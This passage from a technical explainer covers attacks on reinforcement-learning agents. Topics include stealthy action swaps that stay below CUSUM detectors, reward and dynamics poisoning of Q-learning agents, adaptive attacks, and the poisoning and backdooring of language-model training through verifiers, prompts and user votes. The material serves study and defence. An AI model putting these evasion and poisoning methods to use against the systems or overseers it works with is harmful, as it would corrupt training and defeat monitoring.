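Here $P$ gives the normal transition probabilities and $P^{\phi}$ gives those under the attack rule $\phi$. The detector adds up log ratios as the gambler did and raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold, but it resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative. Otherwise, a year of normal operation would push the total so far below zero that an attack could run for months before the total recovered.

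As false alarms become rarer, the shortest achievable delay approaches

$$\frac{\ln \bar{T}}{I},$$

and CUSUM achieves it, as the review *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains. The quantity $I$ is the information rate, the average evidence per step once the attack has begun. Russo and Proutiere define it for a swapped action as

$$I(\pi,\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( P^{\phi}(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\big\|\, P(\cdot \mid s,a) \big) \Big],$$

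averaged over the states that the attacked agent visits and the actions it chooses there. Halving the rate doubles the delay. They call an attack $\varepsilon$-stealthy if its rate is at most $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the parcel robot crosses the tiles at a cautious speed and slips on 5% of moves. An attacker replaces the command with full speed, which raises the slip rate to 20%. Each slip adds $\ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39$ to the total, and each clean move subtracts 0.17. Under attack, the total rises by an average of 0.14 per move. If the robot's owner accepts one false alarm per 1,000 moves, the formula gives a delay of about 49 moves. In that time the robot slips about ten times instead of two or three.

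### Why a hidden attack needs noise

The information rate is finite only if the agent's own action could have produced every next state that the replacement produces. If the robot chooses the carpet and finds itself on a tile, the denominator in $z_t$ is zero, and the agent can tell from that single step that something is wrong. In an environment with no randomness, every swap that changes the next state is detectable in one step, and any other swap does no harm under Russo and Proutiere's assumption about rewards. Random disturbances of the state, which engineers call process noise, make the condition for a finite rate easy to meet, because they allow many next states to follow any action.

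The information rate is stricter than the limit on illusory attacks, which can allow an occasional impossible observation. It averages over attacked experience, so any chance of an impossible transition makes it infinite.

Noise in the rewards also matters if the agent can see the rewards. Russo and Proutiere show that when the reward depends on the executed action, the information rate gains a second term, the divergence between the reward distributions of the chosen and executed actions. If the rewards aren't random, the agent can detect a swapped action as soon as it receives an unexpected reward.

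### Stealing from a shop with unpredictable customers

Russo and Proutiere tested their attacks on an inventory problem. Each day, a shop that can hold 35 items decides how many more to order. An item costs 2 and sells for 4. Holding it costs 2 per day, and every order has a fixed cost of 3. Demand is random and averages six items a day. The attacker changes the size of the orders.

Random demand can hide a missing delivery but not an extra one. If the shop has 10 items and orders 10, it can't have more than 20 the next day, so an attacker who increases the order may be detected at once. If the attacker reduces the order instead, the missing stock looks like higher demand.

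They compared three attackers, tuned to do similar damage:

- A size-limited attacker could change an order by at most three items.
- An information-limited attacker, which could choose its replacements at random, had to keep to a limit of 0.21 on the information rate.
- A deterministic attacker always made the same replacement in the same situation, and paid a penalty for the information it gave away.

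The optimal CUSUM detector took roughly three times as long to detect the information-limited attack as the size-limited one, which is plausible given the delay formula. As long as the shop doesn't run out of stock, ordering three fewer items every day reveals about 0.69 units of information per day, a little over three times the information-limited attack's 0.21. With one false alarm per 1,000 days, the formula gives delays of 10 days for the larger figure and 33 for the smaller. This is only a rough check, because the size-limited attacker didn't necessarily cut every order by three.

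Random replacements help the attacker because they reduce the evidence it leaves by more than they reduce the damage. Suppose a swap lowers the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 40%. An attacker who swaps every time gives away 0.081 units of information per step. One who swaps at random half the time lowers the chance to 50% and gives away 0.020, so it does half the damage but leaves only a quarter of the evidence. The deterministic attacker could not make such compromises, and its information rate was about 0.56 for penalties below roughly 12 and zero for higher ones.

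The threefold advantage comes from one simulated shop at one level of damage. It may understate how weak size limits are in general, because Russo and Proutiere also barred the size-limited attacker from replacements that would have made its information rate infinite. Without that restriction, an attacker that limited only the size of its changes could have exposed itself on the first day.

The information-limited attack was also not quite the best possible. The exact rate is hard to optimise, so the search used an upper bound that adds up the evidence from each possible replacement separately. This makes the search a linear programme, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. But the bound ignores how choosing replacements at random can blur the evidence, so it may rule out some attacks that would have met the limit.

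### When more noise always helps

Their second example is a linear system, a common model of machines that a controller keeps near a target. The next state is a fixed multiple of the present one, plus the effect of the command, plus random noise. The attacker adds a push to the command. In one dimension, a constant push that moves the state by $b$ gives away

$$I = \frac{b^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

per step, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\sigma = 1$, a push of 0.2 gives away 0.02. With $\sigma = 2$, the same push gives away 0.005, or the attacker can push twice as hard for the original 0.02.

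Russo and Proutiere's attacker tries to keep the information rate low and the squared distance from the target high, with a weight $\beta$ on the distance. They prove that an optimal stealthy attack exists only when $\beta$ is below a critical value, $\beta^*$. Above that value, the attacker does best by making the system unstable, and the agent is bound to notice. In a two-dimensional example, $\beta^*$ was about 0.373. As $\beta$ approached it, the controller almost stopped correcting deviations, and both the distance and the information rate rose.

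Their equations imply that doubling the standard deviation of the noise divides $\beta^*$ by four and lets an attacker with the same information rate cause four times the average squared deviation. But the average squared deviation without an attack also quadruples, so the attack is no stronger relative to normal operation. More noise therefore helps the attacker only if absolute deviations matter, as they do for a machine next to a wall.

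The attacker can strike a better balance between damage and detectability by adding its own noise, drawing the push from a normal distribution instead of following a fixed rule. The best average push is the same either way.

Noise in this system adds to the effect of a push without weakening it, so a push of 0.2 moves the state by 0.2 on average, however much noise there is. On the icy floor, noise overrides the command. The earlier bound on the loss captures that effect, but it does not apply to the linear system, where the squared distance has no maximum.

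### An example with two outcomes

This invented example combines the helpful and harmful effects of noise. At every step, an agent chooses between two actions, each aimed at a different outcome. Each action produces its intended outcome with probability $(1+d)/2$ and the opposite one otherwise, so the agent has full control at $d = 1$ and none at $d = 0$. One outcome is worth $D$ more than the other, and the agent always aims for it. The attacker swaps the action at every step.

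The swap lowers the probability of the better outcome from $(1+d)/2$ to $(1-d)/2$, so the expected damage is $dD$ per step. The information rate is

$$I = d \,\ln\frac{1+d}{1-d},$$

which is close to $2d^2$ when $d$ is small. Halving the agent's control therefore halves the damage per step but cuts the evidence to about a quarter.

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and the detector is allowed one false alarm per 1,000 steps, so that $\ln \bar{T} = 6.9$. The damage stops when the detector raises an alarm or the episode ends.

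| Control, $d$ | Chance of intended outcome | Information per step | Average delay in steps | Approximate damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90% | 1.76 | 4 | $3.1D$ |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.081 | 85 | $17D$ |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 0.0050 | 1,380 | $5D$ |

Moderate noise helps this attacker most. With little noise, each swap does a lot of harm, but the attacker can make only about four. With a lot of noise, the attacker is likely to stay hidden for the whole episode, but most of its swaps have no effect.

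When detection comes before the end of the episode, the damage is approximately

$$dD \times \frac{\ln \bar{T}}{I} = \frac{D \ln \bar{T}}{\ln\frac{1+d}{1-d}},$$

which rises as the noise increases. When the episode ends first, the damage is $100dD$, which falls as the noise increases. The two are equal at a $d$ of about 0.185, where the attacker does damage of about $18.5D$.

### How far to trust the peak

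The delay formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare and the attack is not too faint. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, show that it fails for an attacker who makes its changes fainter as false alarms become rarer. They prove more accurate formulas for such faint changes. When the evidence is symmetric, as it is here, these are

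$$\bar{T} \approx \frac{e^h - h - 1}{I}, \qquad \text{delay} \approx \frac{e^{-h} + h - 1}{I},$$

where $h$ is the alarm threshold. At $d = 0.2$, the first gives $h = 4.46$ and the second a delay of 43 steps, about half the earlier figure. The damage is then $8.6D$ instead of $17D$. An exact calculation for the two-outcome case gives a similar delay of 45 steps. The ranking of the three cases stays the same, but the peak is much lower.

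The damage also peaks at some noise level when the episode never ends. The exact calculation puts the maximum at about $13D$, for a $d$ between about 0.05 and 0.07, whereas the simple formula has the damage growing without limit as the noise increases. At the maximum, the detector needs so long to recognise the attack that it would soon have raised a false alarm anyway, and further noise only weakens the swaps.

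Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, found a similar peak for an attacker who adds a steady drift to a randomly moving quantity. They measured damage as the drift multiplied by the delay before detection. The most damaging drift shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\bar{T}}$, where $\bar{T}$ is the average time between false alarms, and the total damage grows with $\sqrt{\bar{T}}$. Making false alarms 100 times rarer therefore lets this attacker do about ten times as much damage. In their model the noise is fixed and the attacker chooses the size of the change, so the result supports the general shape of the trade-off more than the example's specific numbers.

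The example also assumes that the defender knows the attack. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) points out that a real defender may have to estimate the attack from the same data it uses to detect it. Santi and colleagues analyse a detector that has only a model of normal behaviour and raises the alarm when the observed transitions differ from it by more than a fixed threshold. An attack that stays close enough to normal may remain below that threshold for a long time. Such delays in detection would raise the peak and move it towards less noise, because an attacker could then go undetected for 100 steps while doing more harm in each.

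Another assumption is that the attacker never pauses. At $d = 0.8$, an attacker that swaps a random 16% of the actions would last about 100 steps and do about $13D$ of damage by the simple formula, compared with $3.1D$ if it swapped them all. At $d = 0.2$, leaving a few actions alone raises the damage only from $17D$ to about $18.5D$, and at $d = 0.05$, pausing doesn't help at all. Moderate noise is still best for the attacker, but a lack of noise hinders it much less if it can pause.

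Several features of a real system would move the peak. In the simple formula, making episodes four times as long roughly halves the $d$ at which the peak occurs, because an attacker needs more noise to stay hidden for longer. Making false alarms ten times rarer raises that $d$ from about 0.185 to 0.21. A poor connection would also raise it, because lost measurements slow the detector down, as in *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (2025). A defender can combine CUSUM with secret variations in commands that help expose a replayed recording, as in *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Physical Watermarking* (2021). If this increases the information rate, the attacker needs more noise to hide in.

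*Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) stresses that the information rate also depends on the agent's policy, since some actions reveal a change in the environment sooner than others. To compare policies on this point, Russo and Proutiere can take any level of reward and compute the smallest value of their upper bound on the information rate among all attacks that push the agent down to that level. Santi and colleagues suggest that a policy with a slightly lower reward may be the better choice if hard-to-detect attacks do it less harm.

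For some attackers, there is no peak. If the noise is simply added to the effect of a push, as in the linear system, more noise never reduces the absolute damage. And if one bad outcome is enough, as when a robot falls down the stairs, the attacker may not care how soon the alarm sounds. This attacker would prefer no noise at all, because its first swap succeeds 90% of the time at $d = 0.8$ but only 52.5% of the time at $d = 0.05$.

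## How does poisoned feedback lower the future reward of an agent that is still learning?

An agent that is still learning, unlike one with a fixed policy, uses every reward to revise its estimates, and it keeps acting on those estimates after the attack ends.

Q-learning shows how this happens. The agent keeps a table of Q-values, its estimates of the return from each action in each state, and corrects one entry after every step. If an attacker adds a false amount $\delta$ to the true reward $r$, the correction becomes

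$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \delta + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the latest experience. The false reward shifts the entry by $\alpha\delta$. Each later visit with a true reward multiplies the remaining error by $1-\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ the error halves each time. But if the agent stops visiting a state, the error there can last forever.

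### How one false reward spreads

Suppose the parcel robot's tiles have a slip rate of 5%, and the robot has learned the correct values. It prefers the tile route, worth 7.66, to the carpet, worth 7.29. Its learning rate is 0.5. On one delivery, an attacker erases the reward of 10 for reaching the office and never interferes again. The table shows the robot's estimates after each trip over the tiles, assuming it doesn't slip.

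| Trip over the tiles | Value of the middle tile | Value of the tile route from the mail room |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 9.25 | 7.66 |
| First (false reward) | 4.63 | 7.99 |
| Second | 7.31 | 6.08 |
| Third | 8.66 | 6.33 |
| Fourth | 9.33 | 7.06 |
| Fifth | 9.66 | 7.73 |

The false reward halves the robot's estimate for the middle tile. It doesn't yet affect the estimate for the mail room, because the robot updated that one earlier on the same trip. On the second trip, the robot uses the middle tile's low estimate to update the mail room's estimate, which falls to 6.08. The robot now prefers the carpet, even though every reward on the second trip was genuine.

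A robot that always takes the route with the higher estimate will never try the tiles again, and will lose 0.37 on every delivery. If it picks its route at random on 10% of deliveries, it takes the tiles on 5% of them. It needs three more trips over the tiles to correct the mistake, which takes about 60 deliveries on average. By then it has lost about 20 in total reward, twice what the attacker erased.

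A learning rate of 0.5 is high, so this robot would also overreact to a real slip. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the same false reward would lower the estimate for the tile route by at most about 0.35, after nine or ten trips, which is just too little to change the robot's choice.

### A weak attack on a learner with little data

An attacker too weak to mislead an agent that knew the true average rewards may still mislead one that learns from noisy samples. In another invented example, an agent chooses between two actions with mean rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. An attacker shifts each mean by 0.15 towards the other, to 0.85 and 0.75. The better action still has the higher mean, but the gap has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.1.

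Suppose the rewards also vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.5. The agent tries each action $n$ times and compares the averages. The difference between the averages has a standard error of $0.5\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.14 for 25 samples and 0.035 for 400. Assuming normally distributed rewards, the chance of ranking the actions wrongly is as follows:

| Shift of each mean | Gap between the means | Wrong after 25 samples each | Wrong after 400 samples each |
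|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.2% | practically 0% |
| 0.15 | 0.1 | 24% | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | −0.1 | 76% | 99.8% |

A shift of 0.15 misleads the agent only until it has enough data to rank the actions correctly. A shift of more than 0.2 reverses the order of the mean rewards, so more data makes the agent more confident in the wrong ranking.

Without randomness in the rewards, the agent could rank the actions correctly after one sample of each, and the weaker attack would never work. If the standard deviation doubles to 1, the agent needs 1,600 samples of each action, instead of 400, to bring the error back to 0.2%.

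Recovery also depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning with a constant learning rate gives most weight to recent rewards. At $\alpha = 0.1$, its estimates are about as accurate as an average of 19 samples, however long it has been learning. With the shift of 0.15, it would therefore rank the actions wrongly about 27% of the time for as long as the attack continued, compared with 0.7% without an attack. An agent that has been unlucky early on may also stop trying the better action and so never collect the 400 samples.

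### When can reward poisoning succeed?

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) worked out how much an attacker must change the rewards to control a Q-learning agent in the long run. (A different group developed the state-adversarial model.) The attacker can change each reward by at most $\Delta$ and wants the agent to learn a policy of the attacker's choice.

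They first proved that poisoning can move the agent's estimates only so far from the correct values $Q^*$. After enough learning,

$$|Q_t(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)| \le \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side is the discounted total of a false reward of $\Delta$ at every step. At worst, the attacker pushes the best action's estimate down by this amount and a rival's up by the same amount. It therefore can't change their order if

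$$\Delta < \Delta_1 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2} \times \text{(smallest gap)},$$

where the gap in a state is the difference in $Q^*$ between the best action and the next best, and the smallest gap is taken over all states. Below $\Delta_1$, the agent eventually learns the best policy despite the attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps for this reason.

They also proved that the attacker can succeed if

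$$\Delta > \Delta_3 = \frac{1+\gamma}{2} \times \text{(largest gap to overcome)}.$$

The largest gap is taken over the states where the attacker wants a particular action. Above $\Delta_3$, a fixed rule for changing the rewards makes the agent follow the chosen policy in all but a finite number of steps.

In the two-action example, only the next reward counts, so $\gamma = 0$ and both thresholds are 0.2. The difference between the thresholds grows as later rewards count more. For the same gap, $\Delta_3$ is 19 times $\Delta_1$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 199 times at $\gamma = 0.99$. Neither guarantee covers the range between the two thresholds.

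When the slip rate is 20%, for instance, the parcel robot has a gap of 3.25 between carpet and tiles. The theory guarantees that the robot is safe if $\Delta$ is below $\Delta_1 = 0.16$ and that the attack can succeed if $\Delta$ is above 3.09. Adding up the false rewards along each route puts the true threshold at about 0.63. The robot is safer than $\Delta_1$ suggests because its deliveries are short, which limits how many rewards the attacker can change.

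The theory assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. As the two-action example showed, an agent with a constant learning rate in a noisy environment never converges, so a weak attacker can keep exploiting its errors even where the agent would be safe under the theory's assumptions.

### Why it pays to follow the learner's progress

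Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds of attack. A fixed attack changes the reward by an amount that depends only on the state, the action and the next state. In an adaptive attack, the amount also depends on what the agent has learned so far.

Their main example is a row of five cells with the goal at the right-hand end. The agent receives a reward of −0.1 for each move and 1 for reaching the goal. The attacker wants the agent to walk right everywhere except in the leftmost cell, where it should keep bumping into the wall. The thresholds $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_3$ are 0.0069 and 0.132.

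A fixed attack can teach the agent to hit the wall only when the agent is in the leftmost cell. But the agent starts next to the goal and soon learns to go right. It explores at random on 10% of steps, so it moves left on only 5% of them. The paper's equations imply that it takes about 8,000 steps on average to reach the leftmost cell. With one more cell it would take about 153,000, and each further cell multiplies the time by roughly 19, so fixed attacks can need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of cells. The delay comes from the agent's poor exploration, which in this case protects it from the attack.

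The adaptive attacker leads the agent to the far end first. It works as follows:

1. It lists the states in which it wants a particular action, starting with the one farthest from the agent's starting point.
2. It rewards moves towards the first state on the list and penalises others until the agent arrives.
3. There, it makes each false reward just large enough to put the desired action ahead of the others in the agent's table.
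4. It then moves on to the next state, without disturbing what it has already taught.

With a limit of $\Delta = 1$, this attack needed about 30 steps on average before the agent followed the chosen policy. A version refined by a learning algorithm needed 13 steps. The fixed attack, with $\Delta = 0.2$, needed 9,430.

This comparison favours the adaptive attack because the limits differ by a factor of five. At $\Delta = 0.1$, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones. The agent's learning rate of 0.9 also helped, because the false reward needed to change a table entry by a given amount is inversely proportional to the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, it would have to be nine times as large. But even when every attacker had the same generous limit of 2, the time the best fixed attack needed still grew roughly exponentially on rows of 3 to 12 cells, while the time for adaptive attacks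 grew in proportion to the number of cells.

The proof that adaptive attacks need at most polynomially many steps holds only if $k$, the number of states in which the attacker wants a particular action, grows no faster than the logarithm of the total number of states. This is because the bound on the number of steps contains the factor $(|A|/\varepsilon)^k$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\varepsilon$ is the share of random exploration. With two actions and 10% exploration, each additional target state multiplies this factor by 20. The experiments suggest that the bound overestimates the number of steps needed.

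To follow the learner, the attacker needs to know everything except how future random events will turn out, including the environment, the learning algorithm and the learner's current table. Even with this access, it needs a good plan. When Zhang and colleagues used a standard learning algorithm to find an adaptive attack from scratch, the resulting attack did not teach the learner all the target actions in any of four tests, probably because the algorithm rarely found the states that mattered.

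### Exploration under attack

An agent's exploration affects how often it receives false rewards and whether it recovers from them. *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2021) tested this with an attacker who knew nothing about the agent. Whenever the agent reached a goal, the attacker reversed the sign of the reward with probability $p$.

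The agent learned to cross 50 different grids of 20 by 20 cells, with obstacles and goals worth 0.25, 0.5 or 1. On 10% of moves, it went in a direction it hadn't chosen. It used SARSA, which is similar to Q-learning but updates each estimate with the action the agent takes next instead of the best one available. The attacks began after 1,000 episodes, when the agent had learned a route.

Reversing the sign of a share $p$ of the rewards multiplies their mean by $1-2p$. At $p = 0.3$, a goal worth 1 is still worth 0.4 on average, so an agent that knew the averages would keep heading for it. In the experiments, however, performance fell sharply within a few episodes. Agents with low but non-zero exploration rates recovered only partly. Agents that chose actions by the softmax rule, which gives better-rated actions a higher probability, did not recover. Every learned policy failed above $p = 0.4$,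 even though the mean reward doesn't reach zero until $p = 0.5$.

Chance probably explains the difference. The learning rate was fixed at 0.125, so six false rewards in a row turn an estimate of 1 for the final move negative. The agent then avoids that goal and gets few chances to discover its mistake. When true rewards come between the false ones, they partly restore the estimate.

This also helps explain why reversing the reward in every episode took the fewest false rewards. At $p = 0.3$, the attacker needed more than 1,000 false rewards to ruin the policies with the highest exploration rates. At $p = 0.7$, it needed fewer than 400 for any policy that the agent was still following, and attacking every time took about half as many as at $p = 0.7$. The attacker needs no more false rewards once the agent stops reaching a goal.

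The agents that resisted best explored at random at first and gradually stopped over 5,000 episodes. They performed almost normally at attack rates below 0.3, even though the attacks started in the first episode, but failed completely at 0.5 and above. Majadas and colleagues conclude that low exploration rates are more robust, yet an agent that never explored lost its policy at $p = 0.3$. These results come from grids in which only the goals carry a reward, so every false reward corrupts a signal the agent depends on entirely.

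### Poisoning the dynamics

An attacker who cannot change the rewards, for example because the robot computes them internally, may still be able to change how the environment responds to actions. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) compares changing the rewards with changing these responses. The agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless task. To make it follow a chosen policy, the attacker alters the environment so that this policy earns at least $m$ more per step than any other.

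Checking every other policy would be hopeless, because an environment with 100 states and two actions has about $10^{30}$ of them. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that it is enough to check the policies that differ from the chosen one in a single state, of which there are only 100. To rule out action $a$ in state $s$, the attacker can lower its reward by

$$\chi(s,a) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\rho_{s,a} - \rho^\dagger + m}{\mu(s)}\right),$$

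where $\rho^\dagger$ is the average reward of the chosen policy and $\rho_{s,a}$ that of the policy which differs only by taking $a$ in $s$. The last term, $\mu(s)$, is the share of time that this second policy spends in $s$. Suppose it earns 0.02 more per step than the chosen policy and spends a tenth of its time in $s$. For a margin of 0.1, the attacker must lower the reward by $(0.02+0.1)/0.1 = 1.2$. Rarely visited states need larger changes.

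Reward poisoning of this kind is always possible if the attacker can change the rewards enough, but some environments can't be attacked by changing their dynamics. If every state and action earns the same reward, changing where actions lead can't make one policy better than another. When dynamics poisoning is possible, one method is to make the unwanted actions lead more often to the state with the lowest expected future reward, while leaving the wanted actions unchanged. For example, an attacker who wants the robot to use the carpet could wax the tiles to make them slippery.

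The simulations used four states and two actions, left and right. Each action worked as intended with probability 0.9 and otherwise sent the agent to a random state. The attacker wanted the agent to always go right. Reward poisoning succeeded at every margin tested, though larger margins required larger changes to the rewards. No change to the dynamics worked for margins above 0.85. Dynamics attacks were also harder to compute. With 100 states, computing the general reward attack took 0.8 seconds and the general dynamics attack took 157 seconds.

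Against an agent that is still learning, the attacker should alter only the consequences of actions it doesn't want the agent to take. A good learner takes those actions less often over time, so the average amount the attacker changes per step tends to zero. If the agent's regret in the altered environment grows with the square root of time, the share of steps on which it departs from the attacker's chosen policy falls tenfold when training lasts a hundred times longer. An efficient learner is therefore easier to steer. An attack that also alters the consequences of wanted actions can keep its largest single change smaller, but the attacker must keep making changes at every step. In the simulations, the total amount of change under this attack grew in proportion to time.

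A follow-up, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020), lets the attacker change both rewards and dynamics. In the first study, the attacker knows the whole environment but not the agent's algorithm.

*Transferable Environment Poisoning*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), spreads the changes over training. At regular intervals, the attacker looks at the agent's current policy, adjusts the dynamics a little and lets the agent continue learning. The attacker learns when and how to make these adjustments by solving its own MDP, whose states combine the agent's current policy with the changes made so far. The attacker minimises the KL divergence per step between what is happening and what would happen if the agent followed the target policy in an unaltered environment. This penalises both departures from the target policy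 and conspicuous changes to the environment.

Such changes may be hard for the agent to notice, however large they are. The tests in the previous sections compare experience with the environment's normal transition probabilities. An agent that has trained only in the altered environment doesn't have those probabilities, and its estimates will accurately describe the altered environment instead.

### False rewards in language-model training

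Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The model is the agent, a prompt is roughly a state, and a whole response counts as one action. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rewards come from people's preferences between responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program called the verifier checks each response, for example by comparing a math answer with an answer key or by running code.

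The older theory doesn't apply directly to language models, because it assumes that the agent learns from a finite table of states and actions and tries every action in every state again and again. A language model sees only a tiny fraction of possible prompts in training, and each correction changes parameters that also affect its answers to other prompts. Training also ends long before any estimate has converged.

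One part of the theory does have a close counterpart. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied a verifier that makes random errors. They summarise its quality as

$$J = \text{(share of right answers accepted)} - \text{(share of wrong answers accepted)}.$$

A perfect verifier has $J = 1$, and one that guesses has $J = 0$. They analysed GRPO, a training method in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from how each one scores relative to the group. If $p$ is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, then on average

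$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The direction depends only on the sign of $J$. If $J$ is positive, the error rate falls towards zero, and if it is negative, the model gets steadily worse. This is the same threshold as in the two-action example, where the attack succeeds in the long run only if it reverses the order of the means. Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs and found the predicted change of direction at $J = 0$.

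They conclude that noise above this threshold slows learning but doesn't change its outcome, and estimate that training takes about twice as long at $J = 0.5$. The delay can be much longer late in training. If the verifier rejects some right answers, their equations imply that the error rate falls in proportion to $1/t$ instead of $1/t^2$, where $t$ is the training time. Reducing a small error rate a hundredfold then takes a hundred times as long instead of ten times. With a fixed training budget, an agent that learns more slowly therefore performs worse when training ends. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared several kinds of noise at limited budgets, and its results were consistent with noise mainly affecting speed.

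*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct answers in the answer key with the model's own most common wrong answer. Most models did almost as well with up to 30% of the key corrupted as with a clean one. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% corruption in mathematics and science, but both Qwen and Llama degraded at 50% on graph problems. In mathematics, Llama fitted the wrong answers almost as fast as the right ones.

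Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that some earlier reports of robustness to wrong training answers were mistaken because some of those answers were right. After removing the right answers, they found that models trained on wrong answers did 8–10% worse in mathematics than models trained on clean data. In a task that turns questions into database queries, real human errors in the training data lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

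These results are compatible with the threshold theory if one distinguishes independent errors from repeated ones. Rad and colleagues treat each error as an independent chance event, so a right answer that the verifier rejects once will probably be accepted on a later attempt. An error in an answer key, however, recurs every time the model practises that question. $J$ is then negative for the question, and more practice reinforces the mistake. The model can avoid learning it only by generalising from other questions, which some models evidently do better than others. An attacker who can choose which errors to repeat should therefore do more damage than random noise with the same overall error rate.

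Limiting false rewards may not help if the attacker can supply training prompts. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor with about 200 poisoned prompts, roughly 2% of the training data, without altering the verifier.

### Poisoned preferences

Ordinary users can also influence a model if its developer trains it on their votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who could write prompts and vote on the responses, but couldn't edit them or the training data. The attacker asked the model to choose randomly between a true and a false statement, and voted for the false one. This exploits the model's own randomness, because votes can only reinforce something the model has a reasonable chance of saying.

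In the main tests, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2,000 examples, 10% of which were poisoned. Afterward, it picked a false claim about an invented animal on 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. An attacker who could insert examples directly into the training data raised this to 97%. The model's score on a standard test of general ability hardly changed.

The model was much less likely to repeat the falsehood unprompted. In training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with 10–40% poisoned, it still gave its original answers to open questions about invented things and fake news. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of its open answers contained the false claim. An attack that favoured an insecure way of writing code worked better, and the insecure code appeared in 60% of solutions to open programming tasks. The model had presumably seen this pattern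 before, so the votes only had to make it more common.

Honest votes did little to weaken the attack. With 100 poisoned examples about a false stock-market story and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false story 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. In Q-learning terms, the honest votes corrected other entries in the table, so averaging protects a learner only if honest feedback reaches the states the attacker targeted.

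The result may depend on the training method. Most of these experiments used KTO, which learns from approving and disapproving votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of responses, the reported effects were only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones, though Hillel and colleagues describe them as comparable to those with KTO. Both methods adjust the model directly from a stored set of preferences, without training a separate model to predict rewards.

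Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study the older problem of teaching a learner a chosen policy, now with human preferences as the feedback. They analyse how many artificial preferences an attacker needs, both for DPO and for methods that first learn a reward model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) interprets their theory as showing that misleading a learner may take many added preferences. It also notes that a preference indicates only which response is better, so its effect on the learned policy is less direct and harder to predict than that of a false numerical reward.

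A user who votes on responses is also in a weaker position than Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attacker, who sees the agent's estimates after every step and can use them to choose each false reward. Developers usually collect votes and retrain the model later, so the user must submit all the poisoned votes for one round before seeing their effect.

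## Can an attacker create uncertainty that the agent cannot remove?

*Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) describes an attack that aims to keep an agent from learning anything about its true environment, whereas the attacks in the previous section teach it something false. Before training begins, the attacker picks the transition kernel the agent will train in, using a probability rule that may depend on the true kernel. If the attacker chooses the rule well, training reveals little or nothing about the true environment, even if the agent knows the rule and knows it is under attack. An attacker who supplies a malicious simulator, as in the attack by Rathbun and colleagues, would have the access this requires.

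Lu and colleagues illustrate the idea with air defence, but the parcel robot is a simpler example. Suppose the office tiles have a slip rate of either 5% or 20%, with equal probability, and the robot trains on a practice floor that the attacker controls. If the attacker always gives the practice floor the opposite slip rate, a robot that knows this can infer the office's rate. If the attacker instead chooses the practice floor's rate by tossing a coin, the robot learns nothing about the office's rate from training.

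A robot that knows about the coin toss gives the tile route an average value of 5.85, so it takes the carpet, worth 7.29. Half the time the tiles would have been better by 0.37, so its average regret is 0.18 per delivery. A robot that trusts its training has a higher average regret of 0.91. In a quarter of cases it takes tiles that are more slippery than it expects and loses 3.25, and in another quarter it avoids good tiles and loses 0.37.

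An agent that knows the rule can always ignore its training, so on average the attacker can't make it more uncertain than it was before training. The attacker can only prevent it from learning, which limits the attack's effect to the uncertainty the agent started with.

### Measuring what training reveals

Let $X$ be the true kernel and $Y$ the one the agent trains in. Their mutual information is the average amount that seeing $Y$ tells the agent about $X$:

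$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

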